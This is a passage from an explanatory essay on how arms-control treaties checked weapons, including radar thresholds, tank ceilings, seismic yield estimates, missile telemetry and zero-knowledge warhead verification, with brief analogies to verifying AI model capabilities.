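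and agreed not to deploy phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, with a potential above three million. A radar with a mean power of 100,000 watts and an antenna of 30 square metres would be exactly at the limit. So would one with 30,000 watts and 100 square metres.

The product is a good proxy because it largely determines how far away a radar can find an object. If a radar has to search a given part of the sky in a given time, its range increases with the fourth root of the product, other things being equal, so doubling the range takes a product 16 times as large. Satellites can photograph the antenna, and listening stations can pick up the signal and help to estimate its power. The product doesn't measure the quality of the computers and software that process the signal, which also affects how useful the radar is against missiles.

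The threshold was based on one of two large radars that the United States was building in North Dakota. The treaty let each side have two comparable radars at a site defending missile silos. The negotiators agreed that the potential of the smaller American radar would be "considered for purposes of the Treaty" to be three million, so the limit didn't depend on anyone disclosing its exact power.

The treaty exempted several kinds of radar from the threshold, including those for tracking objects in space, so the parties again had to judge what a radar was for. The Soviet Union claimed this exemption for its radar near Krasnoyarsk, although a Soviet note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced into the country. Satellite images could show which way the antenna faced, but they couldn't settle its purpose. The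 thresholds on training compute that some researchers propose for AI rely on the same kind of proxy as the radar threshold.

### Fewer tanks, better tanks

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in 1990, shows how limits on numbers can miss differences in quality. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. A tank was, roughly, a tracked armoured vehicle that weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and had a gun with a calibre of at least 75 millimetres. A Soviet T-55 from the 1950s and a new tank with thermal sights and a computer to aim its gun each counted as one tank.

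Unlike SALT, the CFE Treaty let inspectors visit bases and count equipment, though their hosts could cover sensitive items. States could modernise freely under the ceilings, and the easiest way to comply was to scrap the oldest equipment first. Within NATO, the United States and Germany passed surplus tanks to allies such as Greece and Turkey, which then destroyed older ones. The treaty led to the destruction of more than 50,000 weapons, but fighting power must have fallen proportionally less than the number of weapons. Still, numbers mattered a lot for the main worry, which had been a surprise attack by a huge Soviet tank force.

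### Did states want to compete on quality?

The trade-off between transparency and security explains why states chose limits they could check from outside. But states may also have left the quality of weapons unrestricted because they hoped to outdo their rivals in it. Maurer, cited by Coe and Vaynman, emphasises that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapon in which the Soviet Union had the advantage.

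The documents support both explanations, sometimes on the same page. In January 1967, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1967) commented on a new draft proposal for a freeze. The draft put no limit on changes to missiles as such because American intelligence couldn't detect changes that improved their performance, which supports the verification explanation. But the draft also suggested that the United States might give up Minuteman III, Poseidon and MIRVs under certain conditions, and the Chiefs insisted that these improvements go ahead. They also didn't want to mention MIRVs to the Soviets, and the Defense Department was keeping the subject secret to avoid speeding up any Soviet programme.

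A ban on testing MIRVs could have been verified at least partly from outside, so if verification had been the only obstacle, one would expect the two sides to have tried hard for such a ban before deployment began. In 1970, the United States proposed banning both tests and deployment, but only with on-site inspections, which the Soviets were certain to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment while allowing tests, which would have let it catch up. Neither proposal looks like a serious attempt to reach agreement. The Chiefs did object to relying on a test ban on the technical ground that a country might deploy MIRVs without full-scale tests. Perry agrees that both superpowers had deployed missiles before testing them fully.

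Positions also changed as the competition did. By the mid-1970s the Soviets were improving their land-based missiles, and in March 1977 the Carter administration proposed limiting missile tests and banning new types of intercontinental missile. The Soviets rejected this. They had shown more interest in stopping entirely new kinds of weapon, which the Americans usually developed first. In 1975 Brezhnev had proposed banning new types of weapons of mass destruction, and Perry thought the American cruise missile was about to undo years of expensive Soviet work.

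The hope of winning explains part of the pattern, especially the decision not to limit MIRVs in 1972, but not why the treaties counted launchers when warheads did the damage. Lowenthal attributes this partly to the limits of monitoring. The SALT II rules, which were elaborate ways of estimating something neither side could observe directly, would make little sense otherwise. The CFE Treaty is harder to classify. Its members probably left tank quality unrestricted both because they wanted better tanks and because they didn't want inspectors studying their armour.

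These treaties also limited some capabilities. The naval treaties capped the size of each ship and its guns. In SALT II, the parties promised to limit their weapons "quantitatively and qualitatively", and neither side could increase the volume of a missile silo by more than 32%. The ABM Treaty's radar threshold was in effect a limit on capability. Most of these limits applied to large physical things that changed slowly and that the other side could measure at least roughly from a distance, and none applied to the accuracy of a missile.

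Negotiators sometimes accepted limits that were very hard to check. SALT II treated cruise missiles differently if they could fly more than 600 kilometres, but Perry thought that no feasible inspection could establish a cruise missile's range. Adding 15 or 20 centimetres to the body for extra fuel could roughly double it. A ballistic missile's range was easier to check because ballistic missiles needed long, conspicuous test flights. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper by Milburn and Watman, therefore recommends using observation satellites to check limits on numbers and monitoring missile tests to check limits on performance.

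## What happened when treaties limited performance?

States could most easily check a limit on a weapon's performance while the weapon was operating. A nuclear test shakes the ground and a test missile flies thousands of kilometres, and the other side can measure both. In four cases between the 1970s and 2019, governments tried to work out how well a rival's weapons performed, either from such signals or from the weapons themselves.

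### The size of an explosion

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. From 31 March 1976, it banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield (the energy released) above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit applied to tests, not to the weapons themselves, so either side could keep a bigger bomb if it didn't test it at full power.

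The choice of a 150-kiloton limit had little to do with verification. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the Defense Secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of these limits. The treaty took effect almost two years after signing, and in the meantime the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the limit.

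The parties planned to estimate yields from seismic waves. The fastest of these, called P waves, travel through the body of the Earth to stations thousands of kilometres away. Analysts measure the size of the wave at many stations and average the results to get a magnitude, M. The yield in kilotons, q, then follows from

M = A + B log q + bias

A and B are constants that analysts work out from past explosions of known yield. The United States kept its values for them secret. The bias term corrects for differences in the rock under different test sites.

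The American values came from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under both sites is hot and absorbs much of the seismic wave. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. American scientists had known about this problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

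A small error in estimating the bias causes a large error in the estimated yield, because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. If B is 0.8 and the true bias is 0.4 (realistic but unofficial values), an analyst who corrects for only half of the bias is left with a magnitude error of 0.2. This multiplies the estimated yield by 10<sup>0.2/0.8</sup>, or about 1.8, so a legal test of 150 kilotons appears to be 267 kilotons.

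As soon as the 150-kiloton limit took effect, the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests began to report yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet Union rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the yield estimates needed a correction for bias, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it didn't want to underestimate any Soviet test. Partly as a result, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations during the 1980s.

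The accusers' case depended on the correction, even when they argued from comparisons between tests. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* called any figure for the bias "at best an educated guess", but pointed out that analysts could still compare Soviet tests at one site with each other very accurately. Such comparisons show which test was the largest, but not whether it was over 150 kilotons. Most of the tests that looked too large were at a single site, Shagan River, which is what one would expect if the correction for that site was wrong. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that this was the explanation and that the claims of cheating were incorrect. Other seismologists, who used surface waves to calibrate the estimates, found that the seven largest Soviet tests up to 1982 were nearly identical and close to 150 kilotons, so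 the Soviet Union appears to have tested up to the limit without exceeding it.

### What a factor of two means

Even with the right correction, individual readings were imprecise. The US government put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. This was possible but very unlikely, because a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of producing a reading of 150 or less. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) puts the chance of two such tests both producing readings that low at one in 1,600.

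Smaller violations were harder to detect. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would be measured at below 150 kilotons about one time in five. A legal test of 150 kilotons would be measured above the limit half the time, so one high reading was little evidence of a violation. Averaging over many tests would reduce the random error, but not the error from a wrong bias correction, which shifts every reading in the same direction.

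Analysts could also reduce the random error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = e<sup>(ln K)/√Z</sup>

Combining two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Some of the seismic waves these methods use are weak at a distance, so combining methods worked best with stations inside the Soviet Union.

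Measuring the signal from Soviet explosions of known yield would correct the bias. The original treaty provided for this by requiring each side to hand over the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct testing area. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and some senators opposed ratification because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. The Soviet Union did not hand over the data, which could have resolved those doubts, until 1988.

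### The 1988 experiment

The Reagan administration wanted American equipment at the Soviet test site. Its preferred method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and an instrument records how quickly the cable gets shorter. A bigger explosion produces a faster shock wave. The administration expected an uncertainty factor of 1.3, but this depended on careful preparation, because for yields near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the crushing point changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

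Van der Vink and Paine argue that seismology would have done about as well after calibration. They also argue that officials liked CORRTEX partly because it couldn't monitor a complete test ban, since inspectors have to install it before an announced test. Neither was neutral, as Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan, and van der Vink had directed the congressional study they cite on accuracy. But they also quote a former Pentagon official, Frank Gaffney, who wrote in 1988 that some in government regarded the method's limitations as virtues.

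The two governments agreed to test both methods on one explosion in each country. In August 1988, Soviet scientists went to Nevada for the American test. CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, according to a *Washington Post* report, and the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Americans' preferred instrument had shown an American violation. Soviet seismologists had measured 140 kilotons. The CORRTEX result did not prove a violation, because a reading of 155 kilotons with an uncertainty factor of 1.3 is compatible with any yield from 119 to 202 kilotons.

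The second explosion took place near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, in September. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from seismic waves, very close to the on-site measurements. One explosion can't establish how accurate a method is in general, but this was an independent check of the seismic formula in the region that had caused the dispute, and the result supported the formula.

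In its February 1990 report on Soviet compliance, the US government no longer referred to "likely" violations, only to "past evidence" that some tests had exceeded the threshold. The Senate consented to ratification that September. By then the limit mattered less than it had in 1974, because missiles had become more accurate and no longer needed such large warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) notes that the test treaties had not prevented the development of new types of warhead.

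### How the inspectors measured yield without learning the design

The most informative way to measure yield is to analyse the radioactive debris. But Lamb explains that this can also reveal how the bomb was designed, so negotiators didn't usually consider it. CORRTEX was safer, but its cables also pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, and a detailed analysis of the pulse would reveal sensitive facts about the bomb's design and performance. The inspectors would also spend about ten weeks at the site and need to examine the outside of the canister that held the bomb.

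In 1990, the two countries signed a long protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty that dealt with these risks. Inspectors could generally use the cable method only for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The rules for the equipment worked as follows.

1. The inspecting side brought two identical sets of recording equipment in sealed containers.
2. The tested side chose one set for the measurement and put its own seals on it.
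3. The tested side could then examine the other set in private for up to 30 days.
4. For the sensing cables, the tested side first mixed the parts of the two sets at random and then chose.
5. Each cable ran through an "anti-intrusiveness device", which cut off any signal unrelated to the measurement. The tested side supplied this device from models that both sides had approved, and it alone controlled the trigger once everyone had left the area.

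The inspecting side couldn't safely hide an extra sensor, because it didn't know which set of equipment the tested side would take apart. The set in use stayed under seal, so the tested side couldn't easily tamper with it. Both sides could test the blocking device beforehand and received a copy of the data.

The arrangement still revealed the yield and the geology of the site. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set* quotes an American participant in the 1988 experiment as saying that the Americans had never seen Soviet yields or geological data before. This information was sensitive, but the inspecting side needed much of it to interpret the signal.

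The United States never used its new rights on a Soviet test, because the last one took place on 24 October 1990 and the treaty entered into force that December. American experience with the cable method in the Soviet Union therefore comes from the 1988 experiment, which both governments wanted to succeed.

### Weighing a missile by radio

A missile on a test flight radios back instrument readings, such as acceleration and fuel flow. Engineers need these readings, called telemetry, to find out how well the missile worked, but the other side can record them too. The Mershon Center paper on SALT II describes Rhyolite, a series of American satellites that intercepted telemetry from Soviet tests.

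SALT II allowed each side to test and deploy one new type of intercontinental missile. Both sides also wanted to modernise their old missiles, so they had to agree on how much a missile could change before it counted as new. The limit was a 5% change in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is the weight of what the missile delivers, which includes the warheads, the mechanism that releases them and any decoys.

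Telemetry made it possible to estimate this weight. Suppose a missile's last stage burns 100 kilograms of fuel a second and expels the gas at 2,800 metres per second. The thrust is the product of the two, 280,000 newtons. If the accelerometer on board reads 70 metres per second squared just before the engine stops, the mass at that moment is 280,000/70, or 4,000 kilograms. If the empty stage weighs 1,500 kilograms, the throw-weight is 2,500. A 5% change in the throw-weight would be 125 kilograms, or about 3% of the total mass, so the readings have to be quite precise. (These numbers are invented.)

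Telemetry also contains information about things the treaty didn't limit, such as the guidance system. The negotiators compromised by letting each side encrypt its telemetry except when this impeded verification. But only the listening side knew which readings it needed. When the United States complained about Soviet encryption in the 1980s, the Soviets asked which data it was missing. The Americans wouldn't tell them, because the answer would have revealed what American listening posts could pick up.

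The two sides also argued about the SS-25, a missile the Soviet Union called a modernised SS-13. The United States said its throw-weight had grown by more than 5%, which would have made it an illegal second new type. The Soviets disputed the American figures for the older missile. The Mershon Center paper had predicted in 1979 that the United States could determine the relevant characteristics of Soviet missiles "with great accuracy". That prediction was too optimistic, at least for a 5% rule and a rival that encrypted its data. The dispute was unresolved in 1986, when the Reagan administration stopped observing the SALT II limits.

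START I, signed in 1991, required the parties to broadcast their telemetry unencrypted, with some exceptions, and to exchange recordings along with the information needed to interpret them. This largely removed the problem, because the United States received the data anyway and no longer had to reveal what it could intercept. The treaty also capped the total throw-weight of each side's deployed long-range ballistic missiles at 3,600 metric tons, a cut of almost half for the Soviet Union.

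New START had no throw-weight limit, so its parties had less need for telemetry. They exchanged data on at most five launches a year, and the testing side chose which ones. This built some confidence, but a state could withhold data from a revealing test by choosing other launches. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States stopped providing telemetry that June. The exchange had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

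### A sensor at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so a missile's range determined whether the ban applied. Nobody disputed that it applied to the main Soviet missile, the SS-20. The hard part was making sure that the Soviet Union had stopped building it.

The SS-20 sat on a mobile launcher that could move at night, so satellites might miss it. In the first round of talks, which lasted until 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of practically any site connected with missiles. Officials nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast-cereal factory. The Soviets rejected it. When an agreement began to look likely, American officials had to consider that Soviet inspectors in the United States might learn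 about stealth technology, advanced radar and manufacturing processes. Coe and Vaynman found that the CIA recommended no on-site inspections at all.

In 1987 the two sides more or less swapped positions. The chief Soviet negotiator said that the Americans wanted inspectors only at the gates of missile factories, while the Soviets were offering to let them inside. Some of the Soviet offers were probably bluffs, but the Americans had asked for access that they were not prepared to give themselves. Less than a month before the signing, negotiators were still arguing about which American sites to exclude.

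The final treaty allowed inspections of listed sites and permanent monitoring at one factory in each country. The Soviet factory, which had made the banned SS-20, was difficult to monitor because it also made the SS-25, which the treaty permitted. The two missiles looked similar from outside and had identical first stages, but their second stages had different dimensions. The United States therefore developed CargoScan, an X-ray system that could check the second stage of a missile inside its closed canister as it left the factory. Inspectors could confirm that the missile wasn't an SS-20 while learning little else about it.

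The Soviets later accused the Americans of taking images several centimetres larger than the agreed size. Both sides evidently cared a great deal about how much the sensor could capture. The monitoring nevertheless continued until 2001, when the treaty's inspection period ended.

The sensor couldn't detect missiles made elsewhere, and American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. They accepted this risk because the alternative was to open their own sites to the same searches. The system also relied on existing knowledge of the SS-20. An X-ray of a completely new missile would have shown its dimensions, but not how far it could fly.

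### The 9M729

This weakness mattered when Russia developed a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. In 2014, the United States first publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia eventually acknowledged the 9M729 but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres, just under the threshold.

Dan Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, explained the American case in November 2018, saying that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher for missiles intended for ships or aircraft, and short flights from a mobile launcher. To show a violation, an observer therefore had to establish that both sets of flights involved the same missile.

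In January 2019 the Russian military displayed the missile's launch canister near Moscow, next to the canister of an older missile, the 9M728. The United States refused to attend, but officers told journalists and other countries' military attachés that the new missile was longer because it had a heavier warhead and better guidance, and that its range was slightly shorter than the older missile's.

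The display couldn't have settled the matter even if the Americans had come. A cruise missile's range depends on its weight, shape, fuel load, engine efficiency and altitude, and the outside of a canister shows very little of this. The new canister was about half a metre longer than the old one. Perry estimated that this was more than enough room for the fuel to double a cruise missile's range, so the main disagreement was over what was in the extra space. Taking a missile apart would have revealed much of what was there, but would also have exposed the engine and guidance system.

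A demonstration flight wouldn't have helped much either. A flight of 480 kilometres shows only that a missile can fly at least that far, and Russia could have filled the tank only partly. The American evidence came from intelligence that the United States didn't want to publish in full. The NATO allies accepted the American conclusion and Russia rejected it. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty that August.

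If Coats was right, American intelligence caught the violation by watching the missile's flights, so its range could be monitored. But the parties had no way to prove or disprove the violation together.

### When a limit on performance can work

| What the parties had to check | Did outsiders see the weapon perform? | What linked the signal to performance? | Was a narrow measurement enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
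| Yield of a nuclear test | Yes, every large test shook the ground | A formula, after calibration for the local rock | Yes |
| Throw-weight of a ballistic missile | Yes, in flight tests | Basic mechanics, if the data were readable | Mostly, though telemetry also revealed other things |
| Whether a missile was an SS-20 | Yes, in earlier flight tests | The known dimensions of its second stage | Yes |
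| Range of the 9M729 | Only if they could connect two sets of flights | Very little, for a missile on display | No |

The yield limit was the easiest to check because it restricted the tests themselves. A country complied if it kept the explosion under the limit, even if the bomb was capable of more. A limit on what a weapon can do is harder to check, since a poor test result may only mean that the owner held back. This was less of a problem with ballistic missiles because a general wouldn't want to depend on one that had never flown far. The Mershon Center paper estimates that a country needs ten to thirty flight tests before it can rely on a new missile. The military can trust cruise missiles, however, without testing them at anything near full range.

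Good physics didn't guarantee agreement. Seismologists understood the main error in the yield estimates by 1977, but the accusations continued for more than a decade. The record also includes only a few cases, and the yield limit was undemanding, and both sides had reasons to keep it.

AI models look more like the 9M729 missile than like a nuclear test, because a developer can test a model thousands of times inside a data centre without producing a signal that reveals its score to outsiders. If the developer then demonstrates the model to a rival and it scores 50, the rival learns only that the model can score at least 50.

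## How can an inspector confirm a warhead without learning its design?

The X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory only had to recognise a missile whose dimensions both sides already knew. A nuclear warhead is harder to identify, because the features that distinguish it from a fake are the ones its owner most wants to hide. Past treaties avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. If a treaty also covered warheads in storage, inspectors would need a way to identify them, or a state could hand over fakes for dismantlement and keep the real ones.

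Radiation can reveal what a warhead is made of and how its parts are shaped. Plutonium and uranium come in several isotopes, versions of the same element with different atomic weights. Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so an inspector with a good detector can work out which isotopes are inside and in what proportions. Neutrons passing through the warhead show the shape of its parts. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018) describes one kind of fake with the right shape but cheaper material, and another with the right material in a useless shape. To catch both, the inspector has to check composition and geometry, which together make up much of the design.

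### Thresholds and templates

An attribute check tests whether an object meets agreed thresholds. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* describes a system that Russian scientists built with American support and demonstrated at Sarov in 2009. It checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium weighed more than 2 kilograms, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in material made for weapons.

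A plain 2.1-kilogram lump of such plutonium would pass all three checks. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the parties set the thresholds, the host (the state that owns the warhead) knows exactly which fakes will pass. Tighter thresholds would catch more fakes but also reveal more about a real warhead. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) argue in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* that attributes therefore have to be broad, which makes them easy to match with a fake.

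A template check compares the object with a warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine, so nobody has to state how much plutonium either one contains. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that a system from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, identifies items from just 16 numbers, each a count of gamma rays in one band of energy. Another American system correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components in a blind test.

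Templates are generally harder to cheat than attributes, and inspectors can use them to tell one type of warhead from another. But a recorded template is secret, so someone has to guard it between inspections, and the inspectors need a genuine warhead to record it from. Yan and Glaser report broad agreement that templates suit large numbers of identical items, while attributes suit a mixture of types.

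### A box that both sides must trust

Both kinds of check normally need an information barrier, a sealed system that takes the sensitive measurement, analyses it and shows the inspector only a simple result, such as a green or red light. In August 2000, American experts demonstrated one to Russian officials at Los Alamos. It checked six attributes of plutonium and displayed only yes or no.

The host must be sure the box won't leak secrets, and the inspector must be sure the green light comes from a real measurement. Specialists call the first task certification and the second authentication. They conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the box before it goes near the warhead. After the measurement, the box may contain secret data, so the host won't let the inspector open it.

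In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) note that experts usually expect the host to supply the box. This makes certification fairly easy but authentication extremely difficult, since a hidden switch could turn the light green for any object. They suggest that it may be easier to do the reverse:

1. The inspector supplies a box that can only display pass or fail.
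2. The host takes custody of it and measures the warheads in the inspector's presence. The host commits to the results, so that it can't change them later, but doesn't release them yet.
3. The host keeps the box and can test it or take it apart.
4. Once satisfied that the box was honest, the host releases the results.

The inspector never gets the box back, so the box can't carry secrets out. The remaining danger is that the pattern of passes and fails reveals something other than what the two sides agreed to check. For example, a doctored box might fail every warhead whose core is lighter than a certain weight.

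### Proving a claim and nothing else

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that avoids measuring the secret at all. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which the cryptographers Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s.

Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with cups and buckets. Suppose the host has two cups of 37 marbles each and wants to prove that they hold the same number without revealing it. The host privately puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector then chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, and counts 100 marbles in each bucket.

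If the cups really held 37 and 30, the host could prepare buckets with 63 and 70. Half the time the inspector would pair them as the host hoped, and both totals would be 100. Otherwise the totals would be 93 and 107, which would expose the cheating and reveal that the cups differ by 7.

A zero-knowledge proof has three properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and both sides follow the rules, the inspector will accept it, or at least is very likely to.
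- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the inspector is very likely to reject it, whatever the host tries.
- **Zero knowledge:** if the claim is true and the host follows the rules, the inspector learns only that it is true.

The last property means that an inspector who assumed the host was honest could have written down "100 and 100" before the game began, so the inspector learns nothing about the 37 from seeing those numbers.

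The original proofs were about mathematics. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, gives an example in which a prover knows the two prime factors of a very large number N. Finding square roots in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by N is easy with the factors and very hard without them. The checker squares a secret number and sends the result, X. The prover picks a random number R and sends back R² and X × R². The checker may then ask for the square root of either one, but not both. A fraud can prepare only one of the two answers, so each round has a one-half chance of exposing a fraud. An honest prover gives away nothing useful, because the checker would need both roots to work out a new root of X. In principle, such methods can prove the result of any computation, including one by an AI model, though they can take far more computing than the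 original calculation.

### Neutrons instead of marbles

In the warhead version, a beam of fast neutrons takes the place of the marbles. Only some neutrons pass through the object, so an array of detectors behind it would normally record an image of the inside. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel and add up over several exposures, and the tubes contain no electronics that either side could tamper with.

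Suppose a detector collects 1,000 bubbles when nothing blocks the neutrons, and at one spot the genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 400. The host exposes that detector beforehand until it holds 600 bubbles. Where the warhead lets through enough for 700, the host preloads 300. When the inspector measures a genuine warhead, every detector ends up with about 1,000 bubbles, so the image is flat.

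The counts will vary randomly by about 32, the square root of 1,000. This variation could leak information if it differed between detectors. But the preload and the exposure both follow a Poisson distribution, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count. With careful preloading, every detector therefore has the same average and spread.

An inspection runs as follows.

1. The host prepares one set of preloaded detectors for each object in private, and covers them.
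2. The inspector assigns the sets to the objects at random. One of the objects is the reference warhead.
3. The two sides expose each object to the beam. Each measures the beam's strength with its own instrument.
4. They count the bubbles and apply a statistical test that they agreed on beforehand.
5. The inspector chooses some detectors for a second test. Pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets, and a new exposure shows whether the detectors work.

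A host that presents a fake must also prepare a preload to match it, and escapes detection only if the inspector happens to pair the two. The chance of this is one half with two objects and 1/n with one fake among n objects. Philippe and colleagues calculate that a host with one fake in a group of 26 would be caught 96% of the time. With several fakes, the host's chance of escaping detection is lower because the inspector can mismatch objects and preloads in more ways, but it returns to 1/n if every object except the reference is a fake.

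A real detector can also miss a mismatch. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) call the chance of this β. The cheat's chance of surviving one round is then at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

The first term is the chance of a lucky pairing. The second is the chance of an unlucky pairing that the test misses. The table assumes that every round uses new preloads and a new random choice.

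| Objects, including the reference | One round, perfect test | One round, β = 0.1 | Five rounds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 0.02% |
| 26 | 4% | 13% | 0.004% |

A computer can repeat a mathematical proof thousands of times, but Marleau and colleagues, who reviewed the proposal at Sandia, expected each neutron measurement to take tens of minutes to hours and thought it unrealistic to take many more than tens of measurements per object. According to the table, a few might be enough if β really is as low as 0.1 for the fakes that matter.

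### Three experiments

Philippe and colleagues tested the bubble method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Instead of a warhead, they used five-centimetre cubes of aluminium and steel under a metal hood, with seven detectors in a row behind them. Each measurement combined ten exposures of about four minutes, with a target of 1,191 bubbles per detector.

The matching object gave a flat image. Random variation alone would produce a result at least as uneven 47% of the time. The test easily detected a mirror image of the original arrangement, an extra steel cube and a missing steel cube. In each case, chance alone would produce a result at least as uneven less than once in a trillion tries. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. A genuine object would look at least that uneven about once in 77 tries, so an inspector who rejected only results rarer than one in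 100 would have accepted the fake. A longer measurement would probably detect the replacement. The experiment used only one angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

A more basic weakness of fast neutrons is that they pass through different isotopes of heavy elements in nearly the same way. Hecla and Danagoulian warn that a cheat could replace weapons-grade plutonium with plutonium from a power reactor, or even with depleted uranium, the cheap material left over from enrichment. Using neutrons of several energies would help.

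Vavrek and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a beam of high-energy photons to compare objects. Each isotope absorbs photons at particular energies and re-emits them. The beam passes through the warhead and then hits a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host. The detectors measure only photons coming from the foil. If the warhead contains more uranium-238, fewer photons at the energies that isotope absorbs reach the foil, and the signal is weaker. An inspector who doesn't know the amounts in the foil can't easily calculate the warhead's composition, but can still compare two objects by using the same foil for both.

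The stand-in for a warhead was a stack of depleted uranium plates between layers of plastic that represented explosives. Lead replaced all the uranium in two fakes and half of it in a third. Three measurements of the first two fakes (one was measured twice) differed from the genuine objects by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, and the third fake differed by 4.6. A repeat measurement of a genuine object differed by 1.7, mostly because the beam varied from day to day. An alarm set at 3 standard deviations would have flagged every fake and no genuine object. However, the experiment didn't test fakes that replace one isotope of plutonium or uranium with another, the kind that had motivated the method.

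Real warheads are also much thicker. Vavrek and colleagues estimated that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million would need 15 minutes to five hours per object for each angle, depending on the design. The method isn't strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees a whole spectrum and might combine several peaks to work out the hidden quantities. The host could place plates of undisclosed thickness in front of the warhead, so that this calculation would give only an upper limit.

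The most recent experiment, reported in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), shows the inspector only a few counts. It used slow neutrons, which uranium-235 absorbs strongly at an energy of 8.8 electronvolts. A neutron's energy determines how long it takes to travel the two metres to the detector, so a circuit selects neutrons by arrival time. It counts those that arrive 54 to 58 microseconds after each pulse and compares them with those that arrive between 95 and 105 microseconds, at energies uranium-235 does not absorb as strongly. The second count guards against a fake that blocks neutrons of every energy.

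*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) had already demonstrated the underlying method, but with digital equipment that recorded the full spectrum. The new circuit has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, which are large enough to X-ray or test one by one. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal. An extra sheet of uranium, whose thickness the inspector doesn't know, hides the absolute amount in the object.

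The ratio between the two counts was 0.372 ± 0.008 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 ± 0.016 for depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard deviations. These figures exclude a day when the neutron source was unstable, but the corrected results from that day, 0.382 and 0.465, also show a lower ratio for highly enriched uranium. The two materials are near opposite extremes of enrichment, so this was a fairly easy test. Kowitt and colleagues haven't yet tried plutonium or a fake with the wrong shape.

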